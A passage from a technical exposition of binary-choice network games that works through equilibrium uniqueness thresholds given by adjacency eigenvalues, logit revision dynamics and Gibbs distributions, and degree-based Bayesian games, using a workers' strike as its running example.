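If everyone on the ring has the same average, the ring equation becomes $m = \tanh(\beta(H + 2Jm))$. This is the equation of the complete graph with 2J in place of J, so without a bias it has three solutions once βJ exceeds 1/2.

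For the star, put the second equation into the first. With H = 0 this gives

$$m_c = \tanh\big(\beta J(N-1)\tanh(\beta J m_c)\big)$$

Near the origin, the right-hand side has slope $(\beta J)^2(N-1)$, because a small change in the organiser's average is multiplied by $\beta J$ when it reaches each of the $N-1$ others, and by $\beta J$ again when each of them affects the organiser in return. If $J$ is positive, two more equilibria appear when the slope exceeds 1, which happens when $\beta J > 1/\sqrt{N-1}$.

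This shortcut does not work on the path, because the path's averages differ between positions. A more general argument covers all three networks.

### One condition for every undirected network

If all links run both ways, the equilibria are the flat points of a single function. Let S(m) be the entropy of a choice with average m, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is:

$$S(m) = -\tfrac{1+m}{2}\ln\tfrac{1+m}{2} - \tfrac{1-m}{2}\ln\tfrac{1-m}{2}$$

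It is largest at m = 0 and falls to zero when the choice is certain. Now add the entropies to the common quantity that gives undirected games without shocks a pure equilibrium, with averages in place of actions:

$$\Psi(m) = \sum_i S(m_i) + \beta H\sum_i m_i + \tfrac12\beta J\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}m_im_j$$

The slope of S is −artanh(m). Setting the slope of Ψ in the direction of $m_i$ to zero therefore gives

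$$\text{artanh}(m_i) = \beta\Big(H + J\sum_j a_{ij}m_j\Big)$$

and this is the equilibrium equation for player i.

The second derivative of the entropy S is $-1/(1-m^2)$, which is never above −1. When the averages move in a direction $v = (v_1, \dots, v_n)$, the entropies therefore contribute at most $-\sum_i v_i^2$ to the curvature of Ψ, and the influence between neighbours contributes $\beta J\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}v_iv_j$. Because A is symmetric, the largest ratio of this second contribution to $\sum_i v_i^2$ is the largest eigenvalue of βJA. If that eigenvalue is below 1, Ψ curves downward in every direction, so it has at most one flat point and the equilibrium is unique, whatever the bias H. The equilibrium is still unique if the eigenvalue is exactly 1, because the second derivative of S is below −1 everywhere except at m = 0.

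With H = 0, the condition is also necessary. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to choose each action half the time. If the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1, Ψ curves upward there in at least one direction, so this equilibrium is not a maximum. But Ψ must have a maximum somewhere in the cube of possible averages. That maximum can't lie on the boundary, because the entropy rises infinitely steeply from there toward the interior, so it is a second equilibrium. Reversing all its signs gives a third equilibrium.

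*Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) proves the concavity result for any number of actions. Its bound is 2, which becomes 1 when the two actions have the values +1 and −1. Earlier proofs overestimated by a factor of two how sharply logistic choices respond to payoffs, so they guaranteed uniqueness on only half of this range. Wang also gives a two-action example in which extra equilibria appear exactly at the new bound, so no general condition of this form can guarantee uniqueness over a wider range.

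### Rings against stars

For positive J, the threshold for βJ is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of A. In the table, J is the coupling on each link, including in the complete graph.

| Network | Largest eigenvalue of A | Threshold βJ, 5 players | Threshold βJ, 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | $2\cos(\pi/(N+1))$ | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Star | $\sqrt{N-1}$ | 0.50 | 0.33 |
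| Complete graph | N − 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

A ring and a star of five players have the same threshold, although the star has one link fewer and four of its players have only one neighbour. But their equilibria differ. At βJ = 0.6, in the high equilibrium on the ring, every worker has an average of 0.66 and strikes with a probability of 83 per cent. On the star, the organiser has an average of 0.78 and strikes with a probability of 89 per cent, while each of the others has an average of 0.44 and strikes with a probability of 72 per cent.

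With ten players, the star has a lower threshold than the ring. At βJ = 0.4, a ring of any size has only one equilibrium, in which everyone strikes half the time. A star with seven or fewer workers also has only that equilibrium, but a star with eight or more has three. In the high equilibrium of a ten-worker star, the organiser strikes about nine times in ten and the others about two times in three.

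As a path gets longer, it behaves more like a ring because its ends matter less. At βJ = 1, the averages in the high equilibrium on a path of five are 0.73, 0.93, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.73, compared with 0.96 for everyone on a ring. The missing link substantially lowers the average only for the two workers who lost a neighbour.

A cruder condition, which uses only degrees, guarantees a unique equilibrium when β|J| times the largest degree is below 1. On the star of ten, this covers values only up to βJ = 1/9, a third of the true threshold. The largest eigenvalue of any network lies between the average degree and the largest degree, and is never below the square root of the largest degree. One very well-connected worker is therefore enough to lower the threshold, even if nobody else has more than one neighbour. The number of players matters only through these quantities. *On the Stability of Learning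 in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) reports a similar result for Q-learning, a trial-and-error rule for revising choices. Convergence to a unique quantal response equilibrium depends on how strongly the network connects the players, and not always on how many there are.

The extra equilibria that appear at a low threshold may also involve only a few people. In a plant with thousands of workers in isolated pairs and one star of ten, extra equilibria appear at βJ = 1/3, but at first they involve only the ten workers in the star. Each pair has a largest eigenvalue of 1 and keeps its single equilibrium up to βJ = 1.

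### One-way links

The function Ψ exists only if influence is mutual. Suppose the workers on a star listen to the organiser, who ignores them. Then the organiser's average is $m_c = \tanh(\beta H)$, which determines the workers' averages, so there is exactly one equilibrium however large βJ is. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* proves that the equilibrium is unique in every network where influence never returns to its source, such as a strict hierarchy.

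For one-way networks with feedback and a positive J, the largest eigenvalue of A still gives the threshold at H = 0, but the proof is different. The absolute value of each nonzero average is less than βJ times the sum of the absolute values of the neighbours' averages. Below the threshold, these inequalities can all hold only if every average is zero. Above it, workers who start by expecting a complete strike lower their expectations but stop before reaching zero.

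With mixed signs, players may not converge to an equilibrium even when it is unique. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* measures feedback by the spectral radius of the response matrix, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, including complex ones. If all players revise at once in response to the last averages they saw, an equilibrium is stable when the spectral radius there is below 1 and unstable when it is above 1. On the one-way ring of three where two players want to match the next and the third wants to differ, the spectral radius at zero is βJ. Zero is the only equilibrium for every β, but simultaneous revision drives the players away from it once βJ exceeds 1. If they instead revise at random moments, as in the smoother process of Leonidov and colleagues, zero stays stable until βJ = 2. How well an equilibrium predicts behavior can therefore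 depend on how people revise their choices, which the equilibrium equation does not specify.

### When neighbours want to differ

If J is negative, the largest eigenvalue of βJA is βJ times the smallest eigenvalue of A, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order. On a ring of four, the smallest eigenvalue of A is −2, so with H = 0 the equilibrium is unique up to β|J| = 1/2. Each player in a triangle also has two neighbours, but the smallest eigenvalue is −1 and the threshold is β|J| = 1.

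At β|J| = 0.75, the ring of four has an equilibrium in which two workers on opposite sides strike 93 per cent of the time and the other two 7 per cent. This equilibrium exists because relabelling the actions of every second worker turns the game into the ordinary coordination game on a ring, where each worker wants to match both neighbours. In the triangle at the same β|J|, the only equilibrium has all three workers striking half the time.

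The relabelling doesn't work on a triangle, because if Ann strikes and Bob works, Carol must do the same as one of them. On any ring with an odd number of players, at least one pair of neighbours must make the same choice, and the workers' wishes to differ partly cancel out. The effect is smaller on a longer ring, where one such pair is a smaller share of all the pairs of neighbours. The threshold falls from 1 for three players to 0.62 for five and 0.55 for seven, and it approaches 1/2, the threshold for even rings, as the ring gets longer.

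Networks that contain no rings with an odd number of players, including every star and path, have the same threshold for both signs of J. They are called bipartite because their players divide into two groups, with all links running between the groups. In other networks the two thresholds can differ widely. The smallest eigenvalue of a complete graph is −1 at any size, so among twenty workers who all influence one another, the threshold is therefore β|J| = 1 if they want to differ. If they want to match, it is 1/19.

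The smallest eigenvalue has the same role when players choose amounts instead of one of two actions. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, show that it governs the equilibria in a large class of such games. *Analysis of Equilibria and Strategic Interaction in Complex Networks* (2011) compares their uniqueness condition with an older one based on the spectral radius, for games in which the best reply is a linear function of the neighbours' actions. The smallest-eigenvalue condition guarantees uniqueness whenever the older one does, and in additional cases when no connected component of the network is bipartite. In the triangle, the smallest-eigenvalue condition would limit the strength of interaction to 1, and the spectral-radius condition would limit it to 1/2.

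That gap also matters in the binary game. When β|J| is between 1/2 and 1, the triangle has a unique equilibrium, but simultaneous revision does not reach it. At β|J| = 0.75, if all three workers expect an average of 0.2, they respond with −0.29, then with 0.41, and end up swinging between 0.86 and −0.86. This happens because each worker avoids what the others did last time, so all three lean the same way again. If they instead revise at separate random times, as in the process of Leonidov and colleagues, they return to zero.

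Above β|J| = 1, the triangle also has uneven equilibria. At β|J| = 1.5, for example, one worker has an average of 0.86, another has −0.86, and the third strikes half the time because the other two averages cancel out.

A positive bias adds a conflict of interest. In *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, two groups both benefit from a vaccine, but each prefers to differ from the other. If that preference is strong enough, there is one equilibrium in which most of the first group take the vaccine and another in which most of the second group do. Each group prefers the equilibrium in which its own members are vaccinated. On the ring of four, the two pairs of opposite workers have the same conflict over who gets to strike. But when influence is positive and everyone shares the same bias, the same equilibrium is best for everyone on average.

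### Summed or averaged influence

So far each neighbour has added a separate amount to a worker's payoff, so a worker with ten neighbours feels up to ten times the pressure of a worker with one. Ioannides instead divides the influence by the number of neighbours. With $d_i$ for player i's degree, the equation becomes

$$m_i = \tanh\Big(\beta\Big(H + \frac{J}{d_i}\sum_j a_{ij}m_j\Big)\Big)$$

With H = 0 and J positive, the threshold is now βJ = 1 on every connected network. Let M be the largest absolute value of any player's average. The mean of a player's neighbours' averages is at most M in absolute value, so M ≤ tanh(βJM). If βJ ≤ 1, this holds only for M = 0. If βJ > 1, the equation m = tanh(βJm) has a nonzero solution, and giving every player that average satisfies all the equations, because the mean over each player's neighbours is then also m.

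This result turns Xu's sufficient condition for averaged influence, β|J| < 1, into an exact boundary for coordination without a bias, and extends the results for the complete graph to other networks. For example, at βJ = 1.5, an equilibrium in which most people work despite a shared bias toward striking exists up to H = 0.14J, whether the plant's network is a star, a ring or random.

The choice between a sum and a mean therefore decides whether the shape of the network affects this threshold at all. On the star of ten, the threshold is 1/3 with summed influence and 1 with averaged influence. No single rescaling of J turns one game into the other on a network with unequal degrees, so the difference is more than a change of units. Leonidov and colleagues prefer the sum because it matches models of magnets on networks, and they call the rescaling "a matter of choice". Matching those models is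 a good reason to use the sum if the aim is to apply results from physics, but it is not evidence about how people behave.

Summed influence is the better form when each colleague who strikes would separately resent a colleague who doesn't, because the pressures add up. Averaged influence is better when people want to do what most of their friends do, as in Jackson and Zenou's party game. With summed influence, people with more neighbours lean further toward the prevailing action. In the star of ten at βJ = 0.4, for example, the organiser has an average of 0.81, against 0.31 for the others. With averaged influence and no bias, the organiser and the others have identical averages in every equilibrium with positive J.

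Even with averaging, topology still matters when neighbours want to differ. The threshold for β|J| is 1 on a ring of four and 2 on a triangle, again because a triangle cannot be split into two groups so that all neighbours are in different groups. People in identical positions can also still behave differently under averaging.

### Uneven equilibria on rings

Even though every player on a ring has the same payoff and the same number of neighbours, their averages can differ. *Topologies of Social Interactions* (Ioannides 2001), a working paper that preceded the article, explored these unequal, or "anisotropic", equilibria on rings and lines. A conference version with the same title (Ioannides 2004) describes how local influence pushes play away from an unstable uniform outcome and produces clusters, which Ioannides calls "islands of conformity".

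The ring equation shows how such islands form. Suppose ten workers have H = 0, a positive J and summed influence, and their averages all start close to zero. When they revise, each worker's new average is roughly βJ times the sum of the two neighbours' averages. If all ten averages are equal, each is multiplied by about 2βJ. If they instead form one smooth wave around the ring, positive on one side and negative on the other, the multiplier is a little smaller, $2\beta J\cos(2\pi/10)$, or about 1.62βJ, because neighbours' averages differ slightly.

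At βJ = 0.55 the uniform part grows and the wave dies out. At βJ = 0.7 the uniform part grows by a factor of about 1.4 per round and the wave by about 1.13, so islands of strikers and non-strikers can form before the faster uniform part takes over. This fits Ioannides's finding that the oscillations are generally transient. He also found that closing a line into a ring makes departures from the uniform outcome relatively persistent.

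Once the wave's multiplier exceeds 1, there is an equilibrium with two islands. To see why, consider only lists of averages in which workers on opposite sides of the ring have opposite signs. Zero no longer maximises Ψ among these lists, and because the ring is symmetric, the list that does is an equilibrium of the whole game. The multiplier exceeds 1 when βJ is above about 0.62 in a ring of ten workers, and above 1 in a ring of six. A ring of four with positive J has no uneven equilibrium at any βJ, because workers opposite each other share both neighbours and so must have the same average.

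At βJ = 1.5, one uneven equilibrium on the ring of ten is

$$0,\; 0.90,\; 0.99,\; 0.99,\; 0.90,\; 0,\; -0.90,\; -0.99,\; -0.99,\; -0.90$$

Four adjacent workers almost always strike, and four others almost always work. The two workers between these groups face equal pressure from each side, so they choose on their private reasons alone. Everyone's expectations are correct in this equilibrium, which is stable against small disturbances when βJ is above about 1.02. Below that value, a slight shift in the boundary workers' choices spreads into one of the groups, which eventually disappears. With averaged influence the pattern is the same, but J has to be twice as large because every worker on a ring has two neighbours.

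Strong local influence can therefore keep two groups making different choices even though all workers have the same tastes and want to match their neighbours. Someone who saw only the overall average, which is zero here, might conclude that influence was too weak to matter.

### Random networks

For a large network with irregular links, solving thousands of equations by hand is hopeless, and an outsider often knows only how many neighbours people have. Leonidov and colleagues therefore use the annealed approximation from physics. They start from the configuration model, which fixes everyone's degree and otherwise forms links at random. If players i and j have degrees $k_i$ and $k_j$, the probability of a link between them is about

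$$\frac{k_ik_j}{N\,E[k]}$$

where E[k] is the average degree. The approximation replaces each entry of A, which is 0 or 1, with this probability. Every player then has a weak link to every other player, and players with the same degree have the same average.

The average of a player with degree k becomes

$$m_k = \tanh\big(\beta(H + Jk\,m_w)\big), \qquad m_w = \sum_k \frac{k\pi_k}{E[k]}\,m_k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of players with degree k. The quantity $m_w$ is the average choice of a randomly chosen neighbour. It gives more weight to players with many links, because they are the neighbours of more people. Putting the first equation into the second leaves one equation in $m_w$. At H = 0 its slope at the origin is βJ times E[k²]/E[k], so with positive J further equilibria appear once βJ exceeds

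$$\beta J = \frac{E[k]}{E[k^2]}$$

This is the eigenvalue condition again, since E[k²]/E[k] is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link probabilities. *Ising Game on Graphs*, by Leonidov and colleagues, has the ratio upside down in its formula for the threshold, but their earlier version, *Quantal Response Equilibria in Binary Choice Games on Graphs*, gives it correctly.

Suppose everyone has two neighbours. Then E[k] = 2 and E[k²] = 4, and the threshold is 1/2. The network consists of separate rings, so the approximation is exact. Now suppose 90 per cent of workers have one neighbour and 10 per cent have eleven. The average degree is still 2, but E[k²] is 0.9 + 12.1 = 13, and the threshold drops to 2/13, or about 0.15. At βJ = 0.3, the network with equal degrees has only the half-and-half equilibrium. The approximation predicts that in the high equilibrium of the unequal network, the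 well-connected workers strike 98 per cent of the time and those with one neighbour 59 per cent. If a few players have an enormous number of links, E[k²] can grow without limit as the network grows, and the threshold tends to zero.

The approximation uses only the degrees, but the arrangement of links can matter as much. If the shares of workers with one and eleven neighbours stay the same, but the well-connected workers form a ring and each is also linked to nine workers who have no other neighbour, the largest eigenvalue λ satisfies λ = 2 + 9/λ. It is therefore $1 + \sqrt{10}$, or about 4.16, and the exact threshold is 0.24. If instead the well-connected workers are linked only to one another and the rest form isolated pairs, the largest eigenvalue is 11 and the threshold is 0.09. The approximation gives 0.15, between the two, because it assumes that a worker's degree is unrelated to the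 degrees of their neighbours.

The problem is easier to see in small networks. For the star of ten, the approximation gives a threshold of 1/5 instead of the true 1/3, because the formula for the link probability gives the organiser half a link to each of the other nine workers and four and a half links to himself.

Even when links are random, the approximation is weak for players with few neighbours. A worker with one neighbour cares only about that person, but the approximation replaces that person with a typical neighbour. In the unequal network above, 45 per cent of the workers with one neighbour are in isolated pairs. At βJ = 0.3, workers in these pairs have an average of exactly zero, whereas a worker attached to someone who almost always strikes has an average of about 0.28. The approximation gives both kinds of worker an average of 0.18. Leonidov and colleagues note that it works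 better for players of high degree and argue that its accuracy is "often quite reasonable", because the large connected part of a random network contains more of these players. This argument supports the approximation's estimate of the overall threshold better than its predictions for individual workers.

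## Forecasting neighbours' choices compared with seeing them

So far the workers have chosen without seeing what the others do. Suppose instead that the strike lasts for months and each worker occasionally reconsiders after seeing which colleagues are on the picket line. The payoffs and the distribution of the shocks stay the same, but the predictions change. On a long ring without a bias, expectations can sustain a large majority for striking or for working. When workers see their neighbours' choices, no such majority lasts, although neighbours usually do the same thing.

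### How workers revise

The revision process comes from Lawrence Blume's *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993), where the players live on a grid. Each player has an alarm clock that rings at random moments, independently of everyone else's, so two clocks never ring at once. When worker i's clock rings, i sees the neighbours' current actions, draws new private shocks and takes the better action. With logistic choice, i strikes with probability

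$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-2\beta(H+J\sum_j a_{ij}x_j)\big)}$$

This is the choice probability of the one-shot game, with the neighbour's actual action $x_j$ in place of the expectation $E_i[x_j]$. Worker i then keeps the chosen action until the clock rings again and does not try to predict how colleagues will react.

Because the shocks are new each time, workers keep switching forever, but the share of time that the plant spends in each combination of actions approaches a fixed value. These long-run shares do not depend on where the process started, because any combination can lead to any other. If workers' private reasons never changed and influence were mutual, the process would eventually stop at a pure equilibrium of the game with those payoffs.

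### Why the long run is a Gibbs distribution

If each link carries the same influence in both directions, the long-run shares have a simple formula. Let V be the common quantity that changes by as much as a player's payoff whenever that player switches:

$$V(x) = H\sum_i x_i + \tfrac12 J\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}x_ix_j, \qquad P(x) = \frac{e^{\beta V(x)}}{Z}$$

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Physicists call P a Gibbs distribution.

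We can check the formula by comparing two combinations that differ only in whether Ann strikes. Let $h_A$ be H plus J times the sum of her neighbours' actions. V is higher by $2h_A$ when she strikes, so that combination is $e^{2\beta h_A}$ times as likely under P as the other. When her clock rings, she is also $e^{2\beta h_A}$ times as likely to choose striking as working. These ratios offset each other, so under P the plant moves between the two combinations equally often in each direction. The same is true of every pair that differs in one worker's action, so revisions leave P unchanged. Because this balance holds for each worker separately, the result does not depend on whose clock rings more often, as *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) notes.

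Blume and Durlauf show that when players differ in β and J, the formula requires the symmetry condition $\beta_iJ_{ij} = \beta_jJ_{ji}$ on every link. Averaged influence violates this whenever two neighbours have different degrees. Their example is a path of three players who all start at −1. If player 1 switches to +1 and then player 2 does, the payoff changes each gets from their own switch add up to 4H − 2J. If player 2 switches first, the sum is 4H. Both orders start and end at the same combinations of choices, so no function V can match the payoff changes in both.

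Without V, the process still has a long-run distribution, but the flows no longer balance pair by pair. On the one-way ring where two players want to match the next player and the third wants to differ, usually exactly one player is dissatisfied. That player tends to switch, which makes the player watching them dissatisfied. At βJ = 1, dissatisfaction moves around the ring in this direction about seven times as often as in the other. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) finds that the long-run distribution in such games depends on how often each player revises.

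*Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) finds that long-run distributions are quite different when all players revise at once rather than one at a time, although the expected number of players taking each action stays the same in the two games it compares.

### Why it is not a Bayes-Nash equilibrium

With just Ann and Bob, no bias and βJ = 0.75, the two take the same action 82 per cent of the time in the Gibbs distribution. In the only equilibrium of the one-shot game, each strikes half the time, independently of the other, so they agree half the time. No Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game with independent shocks can produce the correlation between actions that the Gibbs distribution has whenever neighbours influence one another.

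Reading the Gibbs distribution as a static equilibrium, in which everybody chooses at once and already sees what everybody else has chosen, does not determine a single outcome. If Ann's and Bob's shocks are both small, "both strike" and "both work" are each consistent with what they see, and the payoffs don't determine which occurs. Konno and Ioannides point out that simultaneous choices on the ring, the path and the complete graph fail a standard econometric condition for a unique outcome. The revision process avoids this problem because someone always moves last.

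Blume and Durlauf call the distribution a "Gibbs equilibrium", though they hoped the term would not catch on. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) calls it the "logit equilibrium", which can be confusing because economists also use that name for a quantal response equilibrium with logistic choice.

### The ring solved exactly

Konno and Ioannides let one randomly chosen player on a ring revise at a time and solve for the long run as the ring grows. They start from any symmetric two-action game between neighbours. Matching on action A pays a, matching on B pays d, choosing A against B pays b, and choosing B against A pays c. The part of the payoff that depends on i's action is then $x\,S_iS_j + y\,S_i$ per neighbour, where S is ±1 and

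$$x = \frac{a-b-c+d}{4}, \qquad y = \frac{a+b-c-d}{4}$$

Their x is the coupling J, and y is a bias that a player receives once per neighbour.

Without a bias, there is a short route to their result. The probability P(x) depends only on which pairs of neighbours agree. On a long ring, each pair agrees with probability $e^{\beta J}/(e^{\beta J}+e^{-\beta J})$, practically independently of the other pairs, so the average of $x_ix_{i+1}$ is tanh(βJ). For two workers r places apart, $x_ix_{i+r}$ is the product of the r pairs between them, and the correlation is

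$$C(r) = \tanh(\beta J)^r$$

When players on a ring see their neighbours' choices, the correlation between two players' choices at βJ = 0.75 is 0.64 for neighbours, 0.40 at distance two and 0.10 at distance five. When they forecast those choices instead, the expected choice m satisfies m = tanh(1.5m), which has the solutions 0 and ±0.86.

| Long ring, H = 0, βJ = 0.75 | Forecasting, middle equilibrium | Forecasting, outer equilibria | Seeing |
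|---|---|---|---|
| Average choice | 0 | ±0.86 | 0 |
| Correlation between neighbours | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Neighbours who agree | 50% | 87% | 82% |

When workers forecast their neighbours' choices instead of seeing them, those choices are no longer correlated, and there are two outer equilibria in which expectations about the average strike rate are self-fulfilling. Neighbours agree about as often in these equilibria as when they see each other. In the upper equilibrium nearly everyone strikes, so any two workers in the plant agree 87 per cent of the time, however far apart they are. When workers see their neighbours, they form strings of strikers and of non-strikers, on average five or six workers long, and two distant workers agree only half the time.

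A majority can't last on a long ring because the boundaries between strings of workers making the same choice move at random. A worker at a boundary sees one striker and one non-striker. Their influences cancel out, so the worker is equally likely to strike or not. Each choice may shift the boundary by one place, so strings grow, shrink and merge. In the one-shot game nobody sees a boundary, so expectations can hold it in place, as in the two-island equilibrium on the ring of ten at βJ = 1.5. When workers on that ring revise their choices, all ten do the same thing 90 per cent of the time, and any islands soon disappear.

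### Adding a bias

Konno and Ioannides's formulas need correcting when there is a bias. In their rule for a single revision, y appears twice, once for each neighbour, but in their long-run distribution it appears only once. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026) derive V for networks where everyone has K neighbours in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, and correctly include the bias per link K times.

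A prisoner's dilemma from Konno and Ioannides's paper confirms the error. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by f per neighbour whatever the neighbours do, so x is zero and a player with two neighbours weighs a total loss of 2f against the shocks. The probability of cooperating is therefore $1/(1+e^{2\beta f})$. Their formula gives $1/(1+e^{\beta f})$, as if each player had only one neighbour. Their conclusion that cooperation becomes rarer as β grows still holds.

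With a bias of H per player, which equals 2y, the corrected average is

$$m = \frac{\sinh(\beta H)}{\sqrt{\sinh^2(\beta H)+e^{-4\beta J}}}$$

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. Let βJ = 0.75 and H = 0.2J. In the one-shot game, about 12, 34 or 95 per cent of the workers strike, depending on the equilibrium. In the revision process the average is 0.56, so 78 per cent strike in the long run. The uncorrected formula would give 66 per cent.

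The average strike rate of 0.56 doesn't solve the expectations equation either, because workers who expected it of their neighbours would strike with probability 0.76. A worker who sees two strikers strikes 96 per cent of the time, and one who sees two non-strikers only 6 per cent. The average response to what workers actually see is lower than their response would be if they expected the average.

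The gap can be far larger. Konno and Ioannides study a coordination game in which one action is better if everyone takes it and the other is safer. A player gets 5 for matching on the better action and 4 for matching on the safer one. In a mismatch, the player who took the safer action gets 2 and the other gets nothing. At β = 1, the one-shot game on a ring has an equilibrium in which players choose the better action 99.7 per cent of the time. In the long run of the revision process, they choose it less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

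### Networks without rings, and extra links

If there is no bias, the formula for correlation is exact on any network without rings, such as a path or a star, with r as the number of links between two workers. On the star of ten at βJ = 0.4, if workers see one another's choices, every average is zero. The organiser's choice then has a correlation of 0.38 with each of the others' choices, and the others' choices have a correlation of 0.14 with one another. If workers forecast choices instead, the averages can still be zero, but the high equilibrium is also possible.

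When workers see one another, a well-connected organiser does not make unanimity more likely. At βJ = 0.75, all ten workers make the same choice 16 per cent of the time on both a path and a star, because each network has nine links and whether two linked workers agree is independent across links. Joining the ends of the path to form a ring raises the chance of unanimity to 26 per cent. Wang and colleagues prove that adding a link always makes coordination on the favoured action more likely. For a fixed number of links, they find that in large networks, or when β is small, this coordination is most likely when everyone has the same number of neighbours.

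### Grids and dense networks

On a two-dimensional grid, the boundary of a group of strikers gets longer as the group grows, and workers along it resist choosing differently from their neighbours. A majority can therefore persist if influence is strong enough. The table gives the threshold for βJk, where k is the number of neighbours, in very large networks without a bias.

| Network | Forecasting | Seeing |
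|---|---|---|
| Ring, k = 2 | 1 | no threshold |
| Square grid, k = 4 | 1 | 1.76 |
| Cubic grid, k = 6 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Complete graph, total influence J | 1 | 1 |

The physicists Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found the exact value for the square grid in 1941, in their work on magnets. At βJk = 1.5, the expectations equation still gives ±0.86 on the square grid, but the true average is zero. At βJk = 2, it gives ±0.96 and the revision process gives ±0.91, so the forecast is nearly right. *Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025) reports that approximations based on averages are generally considered accurate in four or more dimensions, and tend to work better on networks with a large average degree.

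A worker with many neighbours, each with a small influence, learns little from seeing their choices, because the sum of their actions stays close to its average. Responding to the sum is then almost the same as responding to the average. *Universality of the mean-field for the Potts model* (2015) gives a sufficient condition, which is that the sum of the squared couplings grows more slowly than the number of players n. If everyone has k neighbours with coupling J/k, that sum is nJ²/k, so k must grow without limit as n grows. Deb and Mukherjee (2020), in *Fluctuations in Mean-Field Ising models*, show that even the random fluctuations of the average action match those of the complete graph if the network is well connected and each player has far more than √n neighbours, or far more than 100 in a plant of 10,000 workers.

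Seeing neighbours' choices rather than forecasting them can matter even on a grid if players have a strong bias towards one action. In *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, Blume (1993) removes the shocks and lets players take their best reply whenever their clocks ring. Suppose a worker with four neighbours prefers to strike if at least one of them does. "Nobody strikes" is then an equilibrium of the one-shot game, but two adjacent strikers are enough to spread the strike to the whole grid, since each gives the other a reason to keep striking. A lone striker starts this spread with probability 4/5, because one of the four neighbours' clocks must ring before the striker's own.

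### How long the long run is

On the complete graph at βJ = 1.5 with no bias, the workers' average choice is still zero over the long run, but only because it spends half the time near 0.86 and half near −0.86. With 100 workers, an average choice of 0.86 is nearly 200,000 times as likely as an even split. The most likely averages are therefore the two outer equilibria of the one-shot game, which Leonidov also derives from the constant Z.

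With a bias of H = 0.1J, a plant of 100 workers is, in the long run, over a hundred billion times as likely to be near the high equilibrium as near the low one. But a plant that starts near the low equilibrium must first pass through less likely averages, and the waiting time grows roughly as $e^{0.016N}$. The wait is short for 100 workers, but a plant of 10,000 would in practice never leave. *Sampling from the Gibbs Distribution in Congestion Games* (2021) describes similarly slow convergence in other games. For a large, densely linked plant, the equilibrium that workers start near can therefore predict their behaviour better than the Gibbs distribution does.

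## Players who know only how many neighbours they will have

In the one-shot strike game, workers know the network and their own place in it. But people make many decisions before they know their network. A student who wants to become a diplomat, for example, chooses which languages to learn years before meeting any colleagues, but may already know that the job involves many contacts. Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006) modelled such decisions in *Network Games* by treating a player's degree, the number of neighbours they will have, as their type. Players know their own degree, but they have only a belief about the rest of the network, which is about how many neighbours their neighbours will have.

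The game is easier to analyse when players know only how many neighbours they will have. As Jackson and Zenou point out, behaviour then depends on anticipated rates of interaction, not on who meets whom. Some of the equilibria that exist when everyone can see the network no longer exist, and under certain conditions a player's number of neighbours is enough to predict what that player does.

### The equilibrium condition

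Let $v_k(x, x_1, \dots, x_k)$ be the payoff of a player with k neighbours who takes action x while the neighbours take actions $x_1, \dots, x_k$. It depends on the player's degree but not on the player's name, and it makes no difference which neighbour does what. Let $\sigma(x \mid k)$ be the probability that a player of degree k takes action x, and $P(d_1, \dots, d_k \mid k)$ the probability that such a player gives to the neighbours having degrees $d_1, \dots, d_k$. The expected payoff of action x is

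$$U(x \mid k) = \sum_{d_1,\dots,d_k} P(d_1,\dots,d_k \mid k) \sum_{x_1,\dots,x_k} \sigma(x_1 \mid d_1)\cdots\sigma(x_k \mid d_k)\; v_k(x, x_1,\dots,x_k)$$

The strategy σ is a symmetric equilibrium if, for every degree k, $\sigma(x \mid k)$ is positive only for actions x that maximize $U(x \mid k)$. This is the general Bayes-Nash condition with the degree as the type. It uses the belief P instead of the adjacency matrix A, because players cannot make their choices depend on links they don't know about.

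"Symmetric" means that everyone with the same degree uses the same strategy. In a large population where names carry no information, two people with the same degree face the same problem, so they must act alike whenever that problem has only one best action. If they are indifferent between two actions, half of them could take one and half the other, instead of each choosing between them with equal probability, and a neighbour who can't tell them apart would not notice the difference.

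In the simplest case, each player believes that neighbours' degrees are independent of one another and of the player's own degree. This is approximately true in large random networks generated by the configuration model. A neighbour then has degree d with probability $d\pi_d/E[k]$, where $\pi_d$ is the share of players with degree d and $E[k]$ is the mean degree.

Workers in the strike game who know only how many neighbours they will have must treat each neighbour as a typical one. Under these beliefs, the annealed approximation for the game on a random network is exact.

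### Existence, and who acts more

A symmetric equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many actions. A strategy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each degree. By the fixed-point argument behind Nash's theorem, some strategy is a best reply to itself. Players of the same degree have the same payoffs and beliefs, so everyone can use this strategy.

Galeotti and colleagues can say much more if a neighbour who does nothing counts as no neighbour. Formally, for an action 0 that stands for doing nothing,

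$$v_{k+1}(x, x_1, \dots, x_k, 0) = v_k(x, x_1, \dots, x_k)$$

A game in which friends can borrow a book from one another satisfies this condition, because a friend without the book is no help. So does a game in which the value of speaking a language equals the number of contacts who also speak it.

Ann knows she will have three neighbours, and Bob knows he will have four. If degrees are independent, they expect the same behaviour from each neighbour. Bob would be in Ann's position if his fourth neighbour were certain to do nothing, but that neighbour may act. This possibility makes acting more attractive to Bob than to Ann under strategic complements, and less attractive under substitutes. In every symmetric equilibrium, actions therefore never fall with degree under complements and never rise with it under substitutes. The result requires strict complements or substitutes, because players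 who were indifferent between all actions could follow any pattern.

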